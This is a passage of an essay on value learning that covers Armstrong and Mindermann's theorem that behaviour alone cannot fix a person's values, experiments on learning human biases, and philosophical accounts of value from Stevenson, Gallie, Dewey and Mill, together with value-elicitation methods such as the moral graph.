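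The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a program will usually do this badly. It also depends on every reward function remaining possible. If the program could assume that she usually chooses the dessert that is better for her, it could order cake and expect to do better than a coin toss.

One NIPS reviewer thought that extending Everitt's bound to preferences had taken little work, and that the argument about simplicity was the new part. Another complained that the paper had no human subjects or experimental support. That objection has some force against the conjecture about complexity, which depends on what human judgements are like, but none against the theorem, since any behaviour an experiment recorded would become part of π.

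### The argument on the forum

Armstrong posted about the result on LessWrong because many people instinctively reject it, as he did at first. They point out that people constantly work out what others want. If someone is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, everyone present will agree that he is angry. He will often confirm the guess, and it helps predict what he does next.

One commenter objected that the mathematics never connects "values" to anything observable, so under this definition nobody could find evidence that humans *don't* value making as many paperclips as possible. He compared values to files on a computer. A physicist who simulated every particle in the machine could predict its behaviour without mentioning files, and changing a few words in Armstrong's argument would "prove" that computers have no files. The argument lacks a rough definition, such as that files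 are what you see when you open the file viewer. For values, he suggested that a person's actions serve her values better than most other things she could have done.

In the cake example, this suggestion excludes the pair in which she values nothing, because cake is then no better than fruit, and both pairs in which she picks what she dislikes. At least if the choice is typical of her, it also excludes the pair in which she is better off with fruit but gives in to cake, which is one of the two pairs people would actually argue about. It does not exclude R_π, under which whatever she does is best. The analogy also works less well for values than for files. Two people who disagree about whether a file exists can open the viewer, which they both accept, but values have no equivalent that both sides must accept.

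Armstrong's answer to the general complaint was that both sides are right. He thinks evolution gave humans a capacity for reading preferences from behaviour, roughly an "empathy module", which varies little from person to person. Two observers who watch the same woman will therefore reach similar conclusions about her preferences, and so will she. But people can infer values from behaviour only with the assumptions built into this capacity. He and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They specify what counts as a value or as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them.

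If Armstrong is right about this, the person's agreement with her two observers is weaker evidence than it seems. She interprets herself with the same capacity they use to interpret her, so all three could share the same error.

Armstrong also claimed that these shared judgements work well only in typical situations and would generalise poorly to strange ones, such as a world transformed by powerful AI. Another commenter asked how he knew this and whether they should turn it into a machine learning experiment. Armstrong agreed that this would be good and said he wanted his research to include many more practical experiments. The discussion turned to a program that would learn to play teaching games of Go by watching a master play against students. The experiment would test whether the program could cope when an opponent forced it into a position unlike any it had seen.

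Nobody seems to have published a result from this experiment. In a separate thread, a commenter claimed that assuming simple values and fairly competent behaviour would at least produce values somewhat like the real ones. Armstrong expected the resulting values to be meaningless and wrote that he was trying to think of a way to test this, but that doesn't seem to have led to a published test either. Both proposals would test how well a given set of assumptions works, which is a factual question. To score such an experiment, researchers would need agents whose goals they already knew.

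### The clickbait detector

Armstrong thinks the theorem matters for ordinary software too. In *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, he imagines that Facebook wants to show its users less clickbait. The programmers collect some examples and train a neural network to find posts that people engage with in a similar way. They label these posts as clickbait or not, retrain the network, and check a sample of its decisions, repeating the process a few times until it works.

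Programmers can train a network to detect clickbait in much the same way as they would train one to recognise dogs, but they lack the fairly objective definition that they would have for dogs. Clickbait is roughly something that a person is likely to click on but wouldn't really want to see. Click records show what people clicked on, but not what they wanted to see. The programmers therefore add their own judgements about other people's preferences whenever they choose an example, apply a label or decide that the results look good enough, though they may think of this as debugging.

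Armstrong doesn't object to that, as long as the programmers know they are doing it. People's judgements about clickbait are similar enough for the detector to be useful. He expects it to do worse with users whose judgements differ from the programmers', and with kinds of post the programmers never considered.

### Reports and brain data

Another response is to collect more than choices. The woman could tell the observer that she would rather be someone who eats fruit. A different critic on the forum argued that such statements rule out the degenerate pairs, because people say things like "I do want something". But speaking is also an action, so her policy π already includes what she says when someone asks her about dessert. The rule that returns π whatever she values will therefore return those words too.

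Her statement counts as evidence about her values only if the observer assumes that people in her position usually know what they value and say so truthfully. This normative assumption is fairly reasonable, but people sometimes lie and mislead. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a program to discount such statements by giving it a database of known lies and half-truths. He points out that someone has to label the database, which means asking humans again.

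Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one combination of cards can beat. Bob is betting very confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think her hand is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and her call fits both. Brain data would show how she reaches a decision as well as what she decides.

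If Alice were a program, her code might settle the question. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variable that looks like "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A commenter illustrated the difficulty with a chess program that picks the moves with the highest score. Someone could write another program that picks the moves with the lowest score and run it on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round. The electrical activity would be the same in both cases, although the first program is written to win and the second is written to lose.

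Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm can leave open what an agent values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal version of the argument, describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again. Those are all the facts about the agent. The switch might change the agent's values or interfere with its pursuit of them, or the agent might value pressing whichever button the switch selects.

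Brain data may be very informative in practice, since a human brain has much more structure than this agent. But using it requires assuming that certain internal states are a person's goals and others are her beliefs or impulses. The commenter who described the chess program suggested starting from feelings instead, since misery seems to be bad in itself, not just something people happen to avoid. The normative assumption would then be that the states a person values avoiding are the ones that feel bad. This would settle the sign of R, but only for people who agree that values are about feelings.

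### Learning people's biases

If nobody knows the woman's choice rule, perhaps a program could learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents that moved around grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Half of the twelve kinds of agent also acted with some randomness. The researchers knew the true rewards because they had written the agents. To score each method of inferring rewards, they planned perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

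Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar grids. This doesn't exclude the negated pair, so they added one of two other assumptions. In one method, they gave the program the agent's rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, and it used them to learn how the agent planned. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. They therefore first trained the program's neural network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust.

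Averaged over all the agents, the method with known rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum, and the method that assumed near-optimality earned 86.4%. Assuming that every agent was perfect earned 67.0%, and assuming that every agent was noisily rational earned 79.7%. Learning a choice rule therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network could only approximate planning. With a perfect agent, an exact planning formula earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning. That is true for most of the agents without randomness, but the exact formula earned only 8.7% with an agent whose only flaw was randomness.

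The researchers also tried leaving out the initial training on a perfect planner. The table shows the results for agents that planned perfectly. "Actions predicted" is how often the program correctly predicted the agent's moves after the researchers rearranged the walls.

| How the program learned rewards and choice rule | First trained on a perfect planner? | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
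| By turns | Yes | 86.2% | 62.8% |
| By turns | No | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Together | Yes | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Together | No | 2.6% | 72.4% |

This is about as close as an experiment can get to illustrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the program learned by turns, it predicted the agent equally well with and without the initial training, but without that training, the rewards it inferred were worse than useless. The version with the best predictions also recovered only 2.6% of the reward. This result is harder to interpret because that figure is identical for all twelve kinds of agent, which may mean that the training never really adjusted the rewards.

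*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the same theorem and also learns the link between rewards and behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. With real people, somebody has to decide which cases those are. A researcher could pay the woman to pick the heavier of two cakes and assume that she wants the money, but she might be trying to please him. Her mistakes about weight may also have little to do with how she handles temptation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The normative assumption here is that she wants what the researcher thinks she wants in the training cases, and that she makes the same kind of mistakes elsewhere.

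The alternative is to assume that she is close to optimal, meaning that most of what she does serves her values. That is plausible for someone crossing a room, but it would not help with the daily smoker who says she wants to quit, because people disagree about whether her smoking serves her values.

### Values as the best summary of behaviour

Some people would give up looking for values behind the behaviour and say that a person's values are whatever gives the shortest accurate description of what she does. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning as a formal problem in 2000, observed that a reward function often describes behaviour far more economically than the policy does. On this view it doesn't matter that many pairs fit the behaviour, because the observer uses the shortest.

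For the woman who always takes cake, "she takes cake" is shorter than any description that mentions values. A description of her whole life would probably be much shorter if it used goals, but the shortest one might not divide neatly into a reward function and a choice rule. Even if it did, negating both would give a description about as short.

The critic who defended simplicity gave a harder example. A man says he wants to help the poor, but he gives little, gives it conspicuously, and picks ineffective charities. One explanation is that he does want to help, but this needs a list of reasons why he does it so badly. A shorter one is that he wants people to think he cares. Many observers would accept the shorter explanation, and they may well be right. But always preferring the shorter explanation would also mean treating a weak-willed person's failures as proof that she never wanted to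 succeed.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that describing someone in terms of goals can be a good way to predict her. But people who ask about her preferences often want to satisfy them, and the best description for one purpose need not be the best for the other. Anyone who uses the shortest description for both makes the normative assumption that others should help her achieve the goals that best summarise her behaviour. Armstrong thinks people choose to accept assumptions like this because the assumptions fit their intuitions, though he recognises that others accept them because they believe them to be true.

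## The case that the target is chosen, not discovered

Anyone who infers values from behaviour needs normative assumptions, and on one view people choose those assumptions. The daily smoker's "values" could mean what she buys, what she would endorse on reflection or what pleases her. On this view, choosing between these meanings is a decision about how to treat her, which no experiment can settle.

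Philosophers and alignment researchers have reached this view by several routes, some of which leave more room for evidence than others.

### Disagreement in attitude

The philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they hold conflicting views about the facts, and in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes. According to a summary of his work from Oxford University Press, he thought that ethical arguments usually involve both, but that attitudes predominate. In his view, people's attitudes determine which facts are relevant, and the argument isn't over until those attitudes stop conflicting.

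Suppose a doctor and an anti-poverty campaigner disagree about a cigarette tax, though both accept that 50,000 people would quit and that everyone who kept smoking would pay £300 more a year (the numbers are invented). The doctor supports the tax because people would quit, and the campaigner opposes it because of the extra cost to those who didn't. A study that raised the estimate to 60,000 quitters wouldn't answer her objection. A study showing that most of the quitters would be poor might win her over, since they would save money. Stevenson accepted that science can usually settle disagreements in belief, and that this can help with disagreements in attitude. But people can agree on every fact and still have conflicting attitudes.

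Survey answers suggest that new facts often wouldn't change people's moral views. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes surveyed about 1,000 Americans for *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2022). Roughly 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and roughly 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who thought it wasn't immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. The researchers chose which facts to ask about, so they may have missed the ones that mattered to people. People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds.

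Stevenson's distinction covers only part of the dispute about the smoker. He counted a disagreement about what someone's attitudes are as a disagreement in belief, so evidence can help two researchers who disagree only about what she would endorse after reflection. They may disagree in attitude when they dispute whether to call that her "values". Someone who calls her considered judgements her "real" values is partly recommending that doctors, tax policy and software serve those judgements. Stevenson called such definitions persuasive, because they change what a word describes while keeping its power to influence people.

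The smoker can have the same problem on her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* notes that a moral problem can arise within one uncertain person as well as between people. If she asks whether her purchases or her wish to quit reflects her real values, she may be making a decision rather than discovering a fact.

This argument has little force against people who use the word "value" only to make predictions. A shopkeeper can say that his customers value cigarettes without recommending anything.

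Stevenson's theory also faces a general difficulty because it is emotivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emotivism as the theory that moral terms work much like exclamations and commands, expressing feelings such as approval. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, point out that if moral judgements resemble desires, it is puzzling why people with different moral judgements count as disagreeing. Someone who likes tea and someone who likes coffee don't disagree. The puzzle is less serious when the parties need a single plan. A hospital can't design one programme for smokers that serves both what they buy and what they would endorse. Two software companies would have much less to argue about if each served a different definition to willing customers.

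### Why people keep arguing over the word

Researchers could avoid the argument by giving each meaning its own name. People often refuse to do this, and in 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie offered an explanation. He held that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested, meaning that using them properly involves endless disputes about their proper use. No test like the one a chemist uses to identify oil paint will show whether a picture is a work of art, although people on each side of that argument have respectable reasons.

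Gallie gave several conditions for an essentially contested concept. The word expresses a judgement of worth, and it applies to something with several parts, which people weigh differently. Each side knows this and understands the others' reasons. All sides also trace the concept back to a shared example, so they aren't using one word for two unrelated things, as with a river bank and a savings bank. "Essentially" means that the disagreement is about the core of the concept, not its edges. Many later writers, especially in law reviews, have used the phrase for any heated dispute.

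"Values" fits this description fairly well. By almost anyone's definition, a mother values her daughter if she spends her evenings with her, says her daughter matters more to her than anything, and is happy in her company. Her choices, considered judgements and feelings all match. Disputes start when these conflict, as they do for the smoker, and people have to say which matters most. The condition about worth fits less well, because "he values money" is hardly praise, but "her true values" usually suggests something other people should respect.

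Gallie saw three ways to end such a dispute. The parties might find a new meaning they can all accept, one side might persuade the others to adopt its meaning, or they might agree that the word covers several concepts. Scientists can easily do the last. They could drop the word "values" and speak of what the smoker chooses, what she endorses and what pleases her. Every question about her would then have a clear meaning, and an experiment could help answer it. The hospital would still have to decide which of these three things its programme should serve.

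Gallie thought that some uses of an "essentially contested" concept could be considerably better than others, even if nobody can identify the best one. So the label is not a reason to stop arguing, though some people treat it as one. Hardly anyone would define a person's values as whatever she does, mistakes included. That leaves a few reasonable definitions to argue over, and ruling out the bad ones is still worthwhile.

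### Learning values or defining them

Armstrong, who helped prove that every reward function fits all behaviour, reached a similar position from the technical side. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, he compares the question of whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina.

Nobody has searched space thoroughly enough to rule out the teapot, but a probe sent to the right place would find it if it were there. The football question is different because someone who asks who "really" won already has all the relevant facts. Argentina won according to the referee and the official record, but Diego Maradona scored their first goal with his hand, which is against the rules. The person asking only has to decide whether a team must get the official result fairly to count as the winner.

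Researchers in value learning often assume that a person has a true reward function R and propose a procedure P for finding it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have only described P and called its output the person's values. R might exist, but someone would have to show that it does.

When P gives an odd result, researchers who believe in R will try to make P more accurate, while those who see P as a definition will ask whether it suits their purpose. Armstrong says the second approach helped him find flaws in value-learning algorithms. He adds that even if a true R exists, nobody has defined it satisfactorily, which makes it hard to get closer to it.

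This is a good argument against assuming R without saying what it is, but it doesn't show that R doesn't exist. Experiments can also help to separate what a procedure reveals from what it adds. Suppose P is to ask the smoker what she wants after an hour with a doctor. Researchers could give other smokers an hour with a tobacco lobbyist, or an hour alone. If nearly all of them gave the same answer in every condition, P would seem to be revealing something that was already there. If their answers depended on how they had spent the hour, the choice of a doctor would have determined much of the answer.

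Interviews by chatbot raise the same concern. If the title of *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is right, a chatbot that interviews people to learn their values could also be changing those values. The study is small, with 53 participants whose average age was about 23.

A procedure also has to select its questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are infinitely many comparisons an interviewer could ask someone to make. To find out whether she values integrity, he might ask her to weigh truthfulness against kindness, or ask about keeping a promise under pressure. He can pick these questions only if he already has an idea of what integrity is. The paper makes a similar point about welfare economists who want to exclude choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. That rule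 would exclude a smoker's cigarette purchases but keep her wish to quit. But nothing in her preferences marks addiction as a disqualifying condition, so the economist has to supply that judgement himself.

### Mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova found value judgements within scientific results. Leonard Dung reports in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that she calls an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential or political value judgement. One example is "Long commutes lower well-being." Researchers can time commutes with a clock, but to measure well-being they must first decide what it means for a life to go well. The same applies to claims about efficiency or aggression.

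Another philosopher, Uwe Peters, replied that scientists can remove the value judgement by stating it as a condition. They can say "if well-being is satisfaction with one's life, long commutes lower it", and let others decide whether that definition is right. Even people who define well-being as pleasure can accept this statement. Values would then affect only the choice of topic, as they do in every science.

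Peters's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it is useful to anyone who wants to test value models, because it gives opponents a statement they can test together. But Peters also concedes the point that Alexandrova's side cares about. The experiment supports the conditional as a whole but doesn't show whether to accept the condition. A transport minister who wants to know if long commutes are bad for people needs to know both whether the conditional is true and whether to accept its condition.

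### Whether a measure captures what it is named after

Psychologists do have a standard way of checking their definitions against data. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. No single test establishes it, so the developers of a well-being questionnaire look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Correlation with related measures.** People who score high should also score high on other well-being questionnaires and seem well to their friends. Their scores should have little to do with unrelated things, such as how well they spell.
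- **Prediction.** The scores should forecast things that well-being plausibly affects, such as days off sick.
- **Factor structure.** Factor analysis estimates how many underlying dimensions explain the correlations among people's answers. If all five questions measure one thing, a single score per person should explain most of the pattern. If the answers fall into two clusters, the questionnaire probably measures two things.

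Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron examined this practice in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016). They thought its logic was defensible in theory, because it fits a measure to everything people know about well-being. In practice, they argued, researchers concentrate on correlations and ignore what philosophers have worked out about what well-being is. A questionnaire can therefore pass every check and still measure the wrong thing, since anything closely linked to well-being will correlate with it and predict much of what it predicts.

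Suppose researchers use two scales. On one, people rate how far their lives are going the way they want. On the other, they rate how often they felt cheerful, calm, sad or worried in the past month. Both scales run from 0 to 10, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 2.

| | Satisfaction scale | Feelings scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with the other scale | 0.6 | 0.6 |
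| Correlation with friends' ratings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of factors | 1 | 1 |
| Ada, who is training as a surgeon and is exhausted | 8 | 4 |
| Ben, who has easy days and thinks he is wasting his life | 5 | 7 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't measurement noise. The typical error in one person's score is 2 × √(1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.77, and the typical error in the difference between two people is √2 times that, or about 1.1. A gap of three points is nearly three times as large, so noise is unlikely to explain why Ada is better off on one scale and Ben on the other.

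Combining the scales doesn't help. If satisfaction gets a weight of w and feelings get 1 − w, Ada's combined score exceeds Ben's by

3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3.

She is ahead if w is above a half and behind if it is below. The correlations in the table are the same for both scales, so they give no reason to choose either weight. Someone could ask Ada and Ben which of the two lives they would rather have, but that would be a third definition, on which the better life is the one people prefer.

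More data could still matter. If Ada's answers changed completely whenever the sun came out, researchers would have reason to distrust the satisfaction scale, whatever their theory of well-being. The problem remains when both scales work properly but measure different things that people care about. Researchers who give such questionnaires to language models must also show that the answers reflect something stable.

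### Values in alignment research

Dung applies Alexandrova's idea to empirical research on AI alignment. He argues that this research is "strongly value-laden", meaning that values influence it more than they influence most sciences. He gives two reasons.

One argument is that "aligned" is a mixed term, because calling a system aligned presupposes a judgement about which behaviour is desirable. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will rank highly. Developers often want answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. In a 2022 paper on the method, Yuntao Bai and colleagues let paid crowdworkers judge what was helpful and harmless.

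Dung notes that users may underrate long, nuanced answers because these take time and concentration to read. If such answers are more helpful than users' ratings suggest, models are harder to align by this method than the published results imply. So a general finding about how to align models can depend on what the researchers count as helpful.

His other reason is inductive risk, an idea he takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas. How much evidence researchers should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests leave a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Someone who thinks wrongly passing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than wrongly failing a safe one should pass it only if the chance is below 1 in 101. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should pass it at anything below 50%. Given the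 same test results, the first person would fail the model and the second would pass it.

Scientists can answer this, like the point about mixed claims, by reporting the 10% and leaving the judgment to others. Dung responds that alignment researchers don't consistently do so. None of the abstracts of the empirical alignment studies he discusses identifies any assumption as ethical. He admits that showing how common this is would take a comprehensive review. His claim about current practice is plausible, but he has little evidence for it yet, because his sample is small and he picked it as an illustration.

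Dung wants researchers to state the controversial value assumptions on which their results depend, and to work out how the results would change under different ones. When an important assumption is hard to defend, they should present the finding as conditional on it. He doesn't think they can do this for every assumption, because the conditions would soon become unmanageable and selecting the alternatives takes further value judgements. He therefore also wants outside scrutiny, for example from ethicists and citizens' panels, in which a representative group of people hears from experts and then deliberates. He thinks researchers should take account of a panel's verdict without treating it as final. He would also increase public funding, because a few companies with commercial interests do much of the leading work.

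These remedies would make the choice of how to define "aligned" visible and let more people take part in it, but none of them would show which definition is correct.

### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about a target might still agree on a way to choose one, as two neighbours can let a surveyor decide where the fence goes. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether Americans would accept this for moral disputes. They asked their 1,000 or so respondents how far they agreed that a good social policy is one that:

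- comes from a representative body, such as an elected government
- comes from a team of world-class experts
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
- maximises happiness
- has most people's consent
- has the agreement of the respondent's friends and family

Respondents first rated these with no scenario. They then rated them for an imagined future society in which everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, considers all perspectives and wants the best solution. In the third condition, this society reached the opposite of the respondent's own moral view, and in the fourth, the opposite of her view on abortion.

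Average agreement rose for the ideal society and fell when the outcome contradicted the respondent's own view, most of all on abortion. Even then, respondents on balance agreed with six of the seven methods, all except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular method.

One reason to discount this is that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked. These respondents also came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and weren't nationally representative. Most expected each method to produce results closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to agree more with the method, though all of these correlations were below 0.5.

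In a second survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to make the agreement disappear. Rewording the answers made little difference. Agreement fell when the decision-makers had different moral or political views from the respondent, and when the question included a reminder that people have flaws. It fell sharply when benevolent AIs replaced the wise humans of the ideal society. So people's support for a method depends partly on who uses it and what results they expect from it.

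A third survey, also called *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, asked another 1,000 Americans about instructions for a powerful AI system. The system was a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot worker. Its instructions could be:

- whatever the company that made it wanted
- whatever a wide range of people told it they preferred
- the values of its users
- what its users would do if they had a very long time to think
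- to consider many possible outcomes and take the action with the best outcome for society

Letting the company decide did very badly throughout. Relying on the users' values did well, except for the government adviser. Seeking the best outcome for society did well in every setting.

The last result is less encouraging than it looks, because respondents agreed on the phrase "best for society", which Gallie would have recognised as contested, without having to say what makes an outcome best. One may have been thinking of a country with no abortions and another of a country where abortion is freely available.

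The answers about the seven methods have a related weakness, because someone who approved of both an elected government and a panel of experts hasn't said which policy to adopt if the two recommend opposite ones. Two of the seven, maximising happiness and gaining most people's consent, are closer to targets than to ways of choosing one. The surveys do suggest that many Americans would give a fair process some authority over policy even when the result goes against them, at least when the question is hypothetical. But people can accept a result they think is wrong, as they might a court's verdict, so their acceptance doesn't make the result a measurement of their values.

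### The moral graph

In a trial reported in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, how a chatbot should respond to one of three messages. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. In the second, a parent wanted to control a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework. In the third, a user asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

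GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, interviewed the participants about what they paid attention to when they made choices of this kind. It turned each person's answers into a "values card", a short list of those things under a title. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good thing lay behind the slogan, or about a time when they had lived by it. In the end, 97% of participants had a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder".

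GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values, for that kind of situation only. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. If one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score.

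Of the participants asked, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants and 70.3% said they had learned something about the others' values. Each participant also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs was placed fairly. The process scored higher than an earlier method in which people vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. People whose opening remarks were highly ideological felt as well represented as the rest.

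These are good results for fifteen minutes' work on divisive questions. But the 89% of participants were judging only a value and its two neighbours, and nobody had yet seen how a model trained on the graph would answer the girl. Some of the agreement may also have come from the stories, which GPT-4 wrote to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

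The researchers also defined "values" before the first interview. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Choosing a restaurant because it is open is just practical, but choosing it because it is a good place for an intimate talk with a friend may reflect a value. They say that most conflicts between values are illusory, often because one of the supposed values is really a slogan. A participant who believes that abortion is murder may regard this as her most important response to the girl's question. The interviewer replaces it with something more personal, such as helping the girl find people with more experience of life. The participant may sincerely endorse the new card, and the 89.1% figure is good evidence that most people did. But the process has removed part of the disagreement by definition.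 The researchers left out the conflicts that remained, about 4% of cases.

The rule for combining judgements mattered too. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said she had had or considered one. These women expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see the rise as a sign that the process brings out expertise. But this is evidence from one value in one scenario, and some of the other participants might not accept that these women are the experts. Even people who agreed to let the group decide would have had to choose between the two ways of counting, and they couldn't have determined from the data which was fairer.

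In 2024 the team was training a model on a larger graph, but no trial of it seems to have been published since. All three researchers helped write *Full-Stack Alignment*, a position paper that proposes a wider class of "thick" models of value. These would record why people hold their values and how they distinguish them from tastes, fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues describe such models as "still mostly theoretical". A harder test of the moral graph would be to show participants the trained model's answer to the girl, and ask those who dislike it whether they still think the process was fair.

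## The case that value judgements themselves answer to experience

Evidence can bear on the choice of what "values" means if the American philosopher John Dewey was right. In his *Theory of valuation* (1939) and elsewhere, he argued that even a judgement about what someone ought to value contains a prediction, which people test when they act on the judgement.

### Valuations as hypotheses

Dewey separated liking a thing from judging that it is good. In "The Construction of Good", a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, he contrasts "satisfying" with "satisfactory". A woman who calls ice cream satisfying reports how she feels now, while calling it satisfactory predicts that it "will do", meaning that it will still serve her after its consequences arrive.

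The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson wrote, illustrates this with someone who can't digest lactose. The test goes roughly like this:

1. She eats ice cream out of habit, gets stomach aches, and works out that the ice cream is causing them.
2. She considers giving it up, taking pills with it, or buying a lactose-free kind, and imagines the consequences of each.
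3. She judges that the lactose-free kind is best. This predicts that she will enjoy it about as much, without the pain or the bother of pills.
4. She tries it. If it tastes of cardboard, her judgement was wrong and she revises it.

Anderson sums up the general form of a value judgement as "try it, you'll like it". Even a successful judgement remains provisional, because circumstances change and there are always untried alternatives. Welchman (2010) says in *Dewey's moral philosophy* that Dewey thought value judgements could be true or false in a practical sense, but did not conclude from this that there are specifically moral facts.

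The standard objection is that this only tests means. The woman may have found a good way to get pleasure without pain, but she hasn't shown that pleasure is worth having. Dewey replied that people can't sensibly fix their ends before they know what achieving them will require. Anderson imagines a walker on her way to a lake who comes to a ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. She learns from finding out about the means that getting to the lake isn't worth it today.

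Her conclusion depended partly on her fear of injury, which she never tested. Dewey accepted this. He thought any inquiry stops somewhere at "the brute act of holding something dear", though she could question her fear on another occasion. That explains how one person can revise any of her ends, a few at a time, but it is less helpful when two people hold different things dear. The doctor and the anti-poverty campaigner who disagreed about a cigarette tax could both watch it operate for ten years, and he might find it satisfactory while she did not.

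Acting on a judgement can also change the person testing it, which Dewey thought was part of the point. A man who needs a suit for job interviews may start out caring mostly about price and durability, and come to care about style as he thinks about what the suit is for. But many people who try cigarettes also come to like them, partly because smoking creates the craving that the next cigarette relieves. Dewey would tell them to look at the wider consequences, and for the many smokers who regret having started, the test has in effect failed. Others don't regret it, but they are judging by tastes that smoking helped to form. Someone has to decide whether their tastes before or after they started should count, and more smoking won't settle that.

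### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society should tolerate "experiments in living", so that people could find out in practice which ways of life are worthwhile. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's early life as one of these experiments. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that happiness consists of pleasure, that pleasures differ only in amount, and that education can attach pleasure to almost any object. Mill was supposed to find happiness in improving society.

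In 1826, aged 20, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised he wouldn't, and fell into a depression. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, his friendships with Thomas Carlyle and Samuel Coleridge also helped. He came to think that his training had been too intellectual and had ignored his emotional needs. He remained a utilitarian, but he gave feeling and the development of character a much larger place in happiness, and held that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

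On Anderson's reading, Bentham's theory made a false prediction about Mill and could explain neither his crisis nor his recovery, while the theory Mill later developed could explain both. She treats a notion such as a "higher" pleasure rather as a physicist treats an unobservable particle. No single observation defines it, but people have reason to accept it if it helps them make sense of what happens when they live in different ways.

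This was a flawed experiment, with one subject and no control group, and Mill may have been exhausted. A follower of Bentham could also blame an auxiliary assumption, such as the belief that James Mill knew how to educate a child. But the test was fair in one important respect. Bentham's theory holds that unhappiness is bad, so his followers can't dismiss Mill's unhappiness as irrelevant. An ascetic who thinks a good life may be miserable could dismiss it. Experience therefore counts most clearly against a way of life that fails by its own standard.

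### Research guided by values

Anderson's *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004) argues that values corrupt research only when they drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. She is responding to the common view that values can only corrupt research, because researchers will find what they want to find. Her example is feminist research on divorce. Researchers who regard divorce as the breakdown of a proper family tend to look for damage. A team led by the psychologist Abigail Stewart thought that divorce might also give people a chance to grow, so they looked for gains as well as losses, and for differences between the families who did well and those who did badly.

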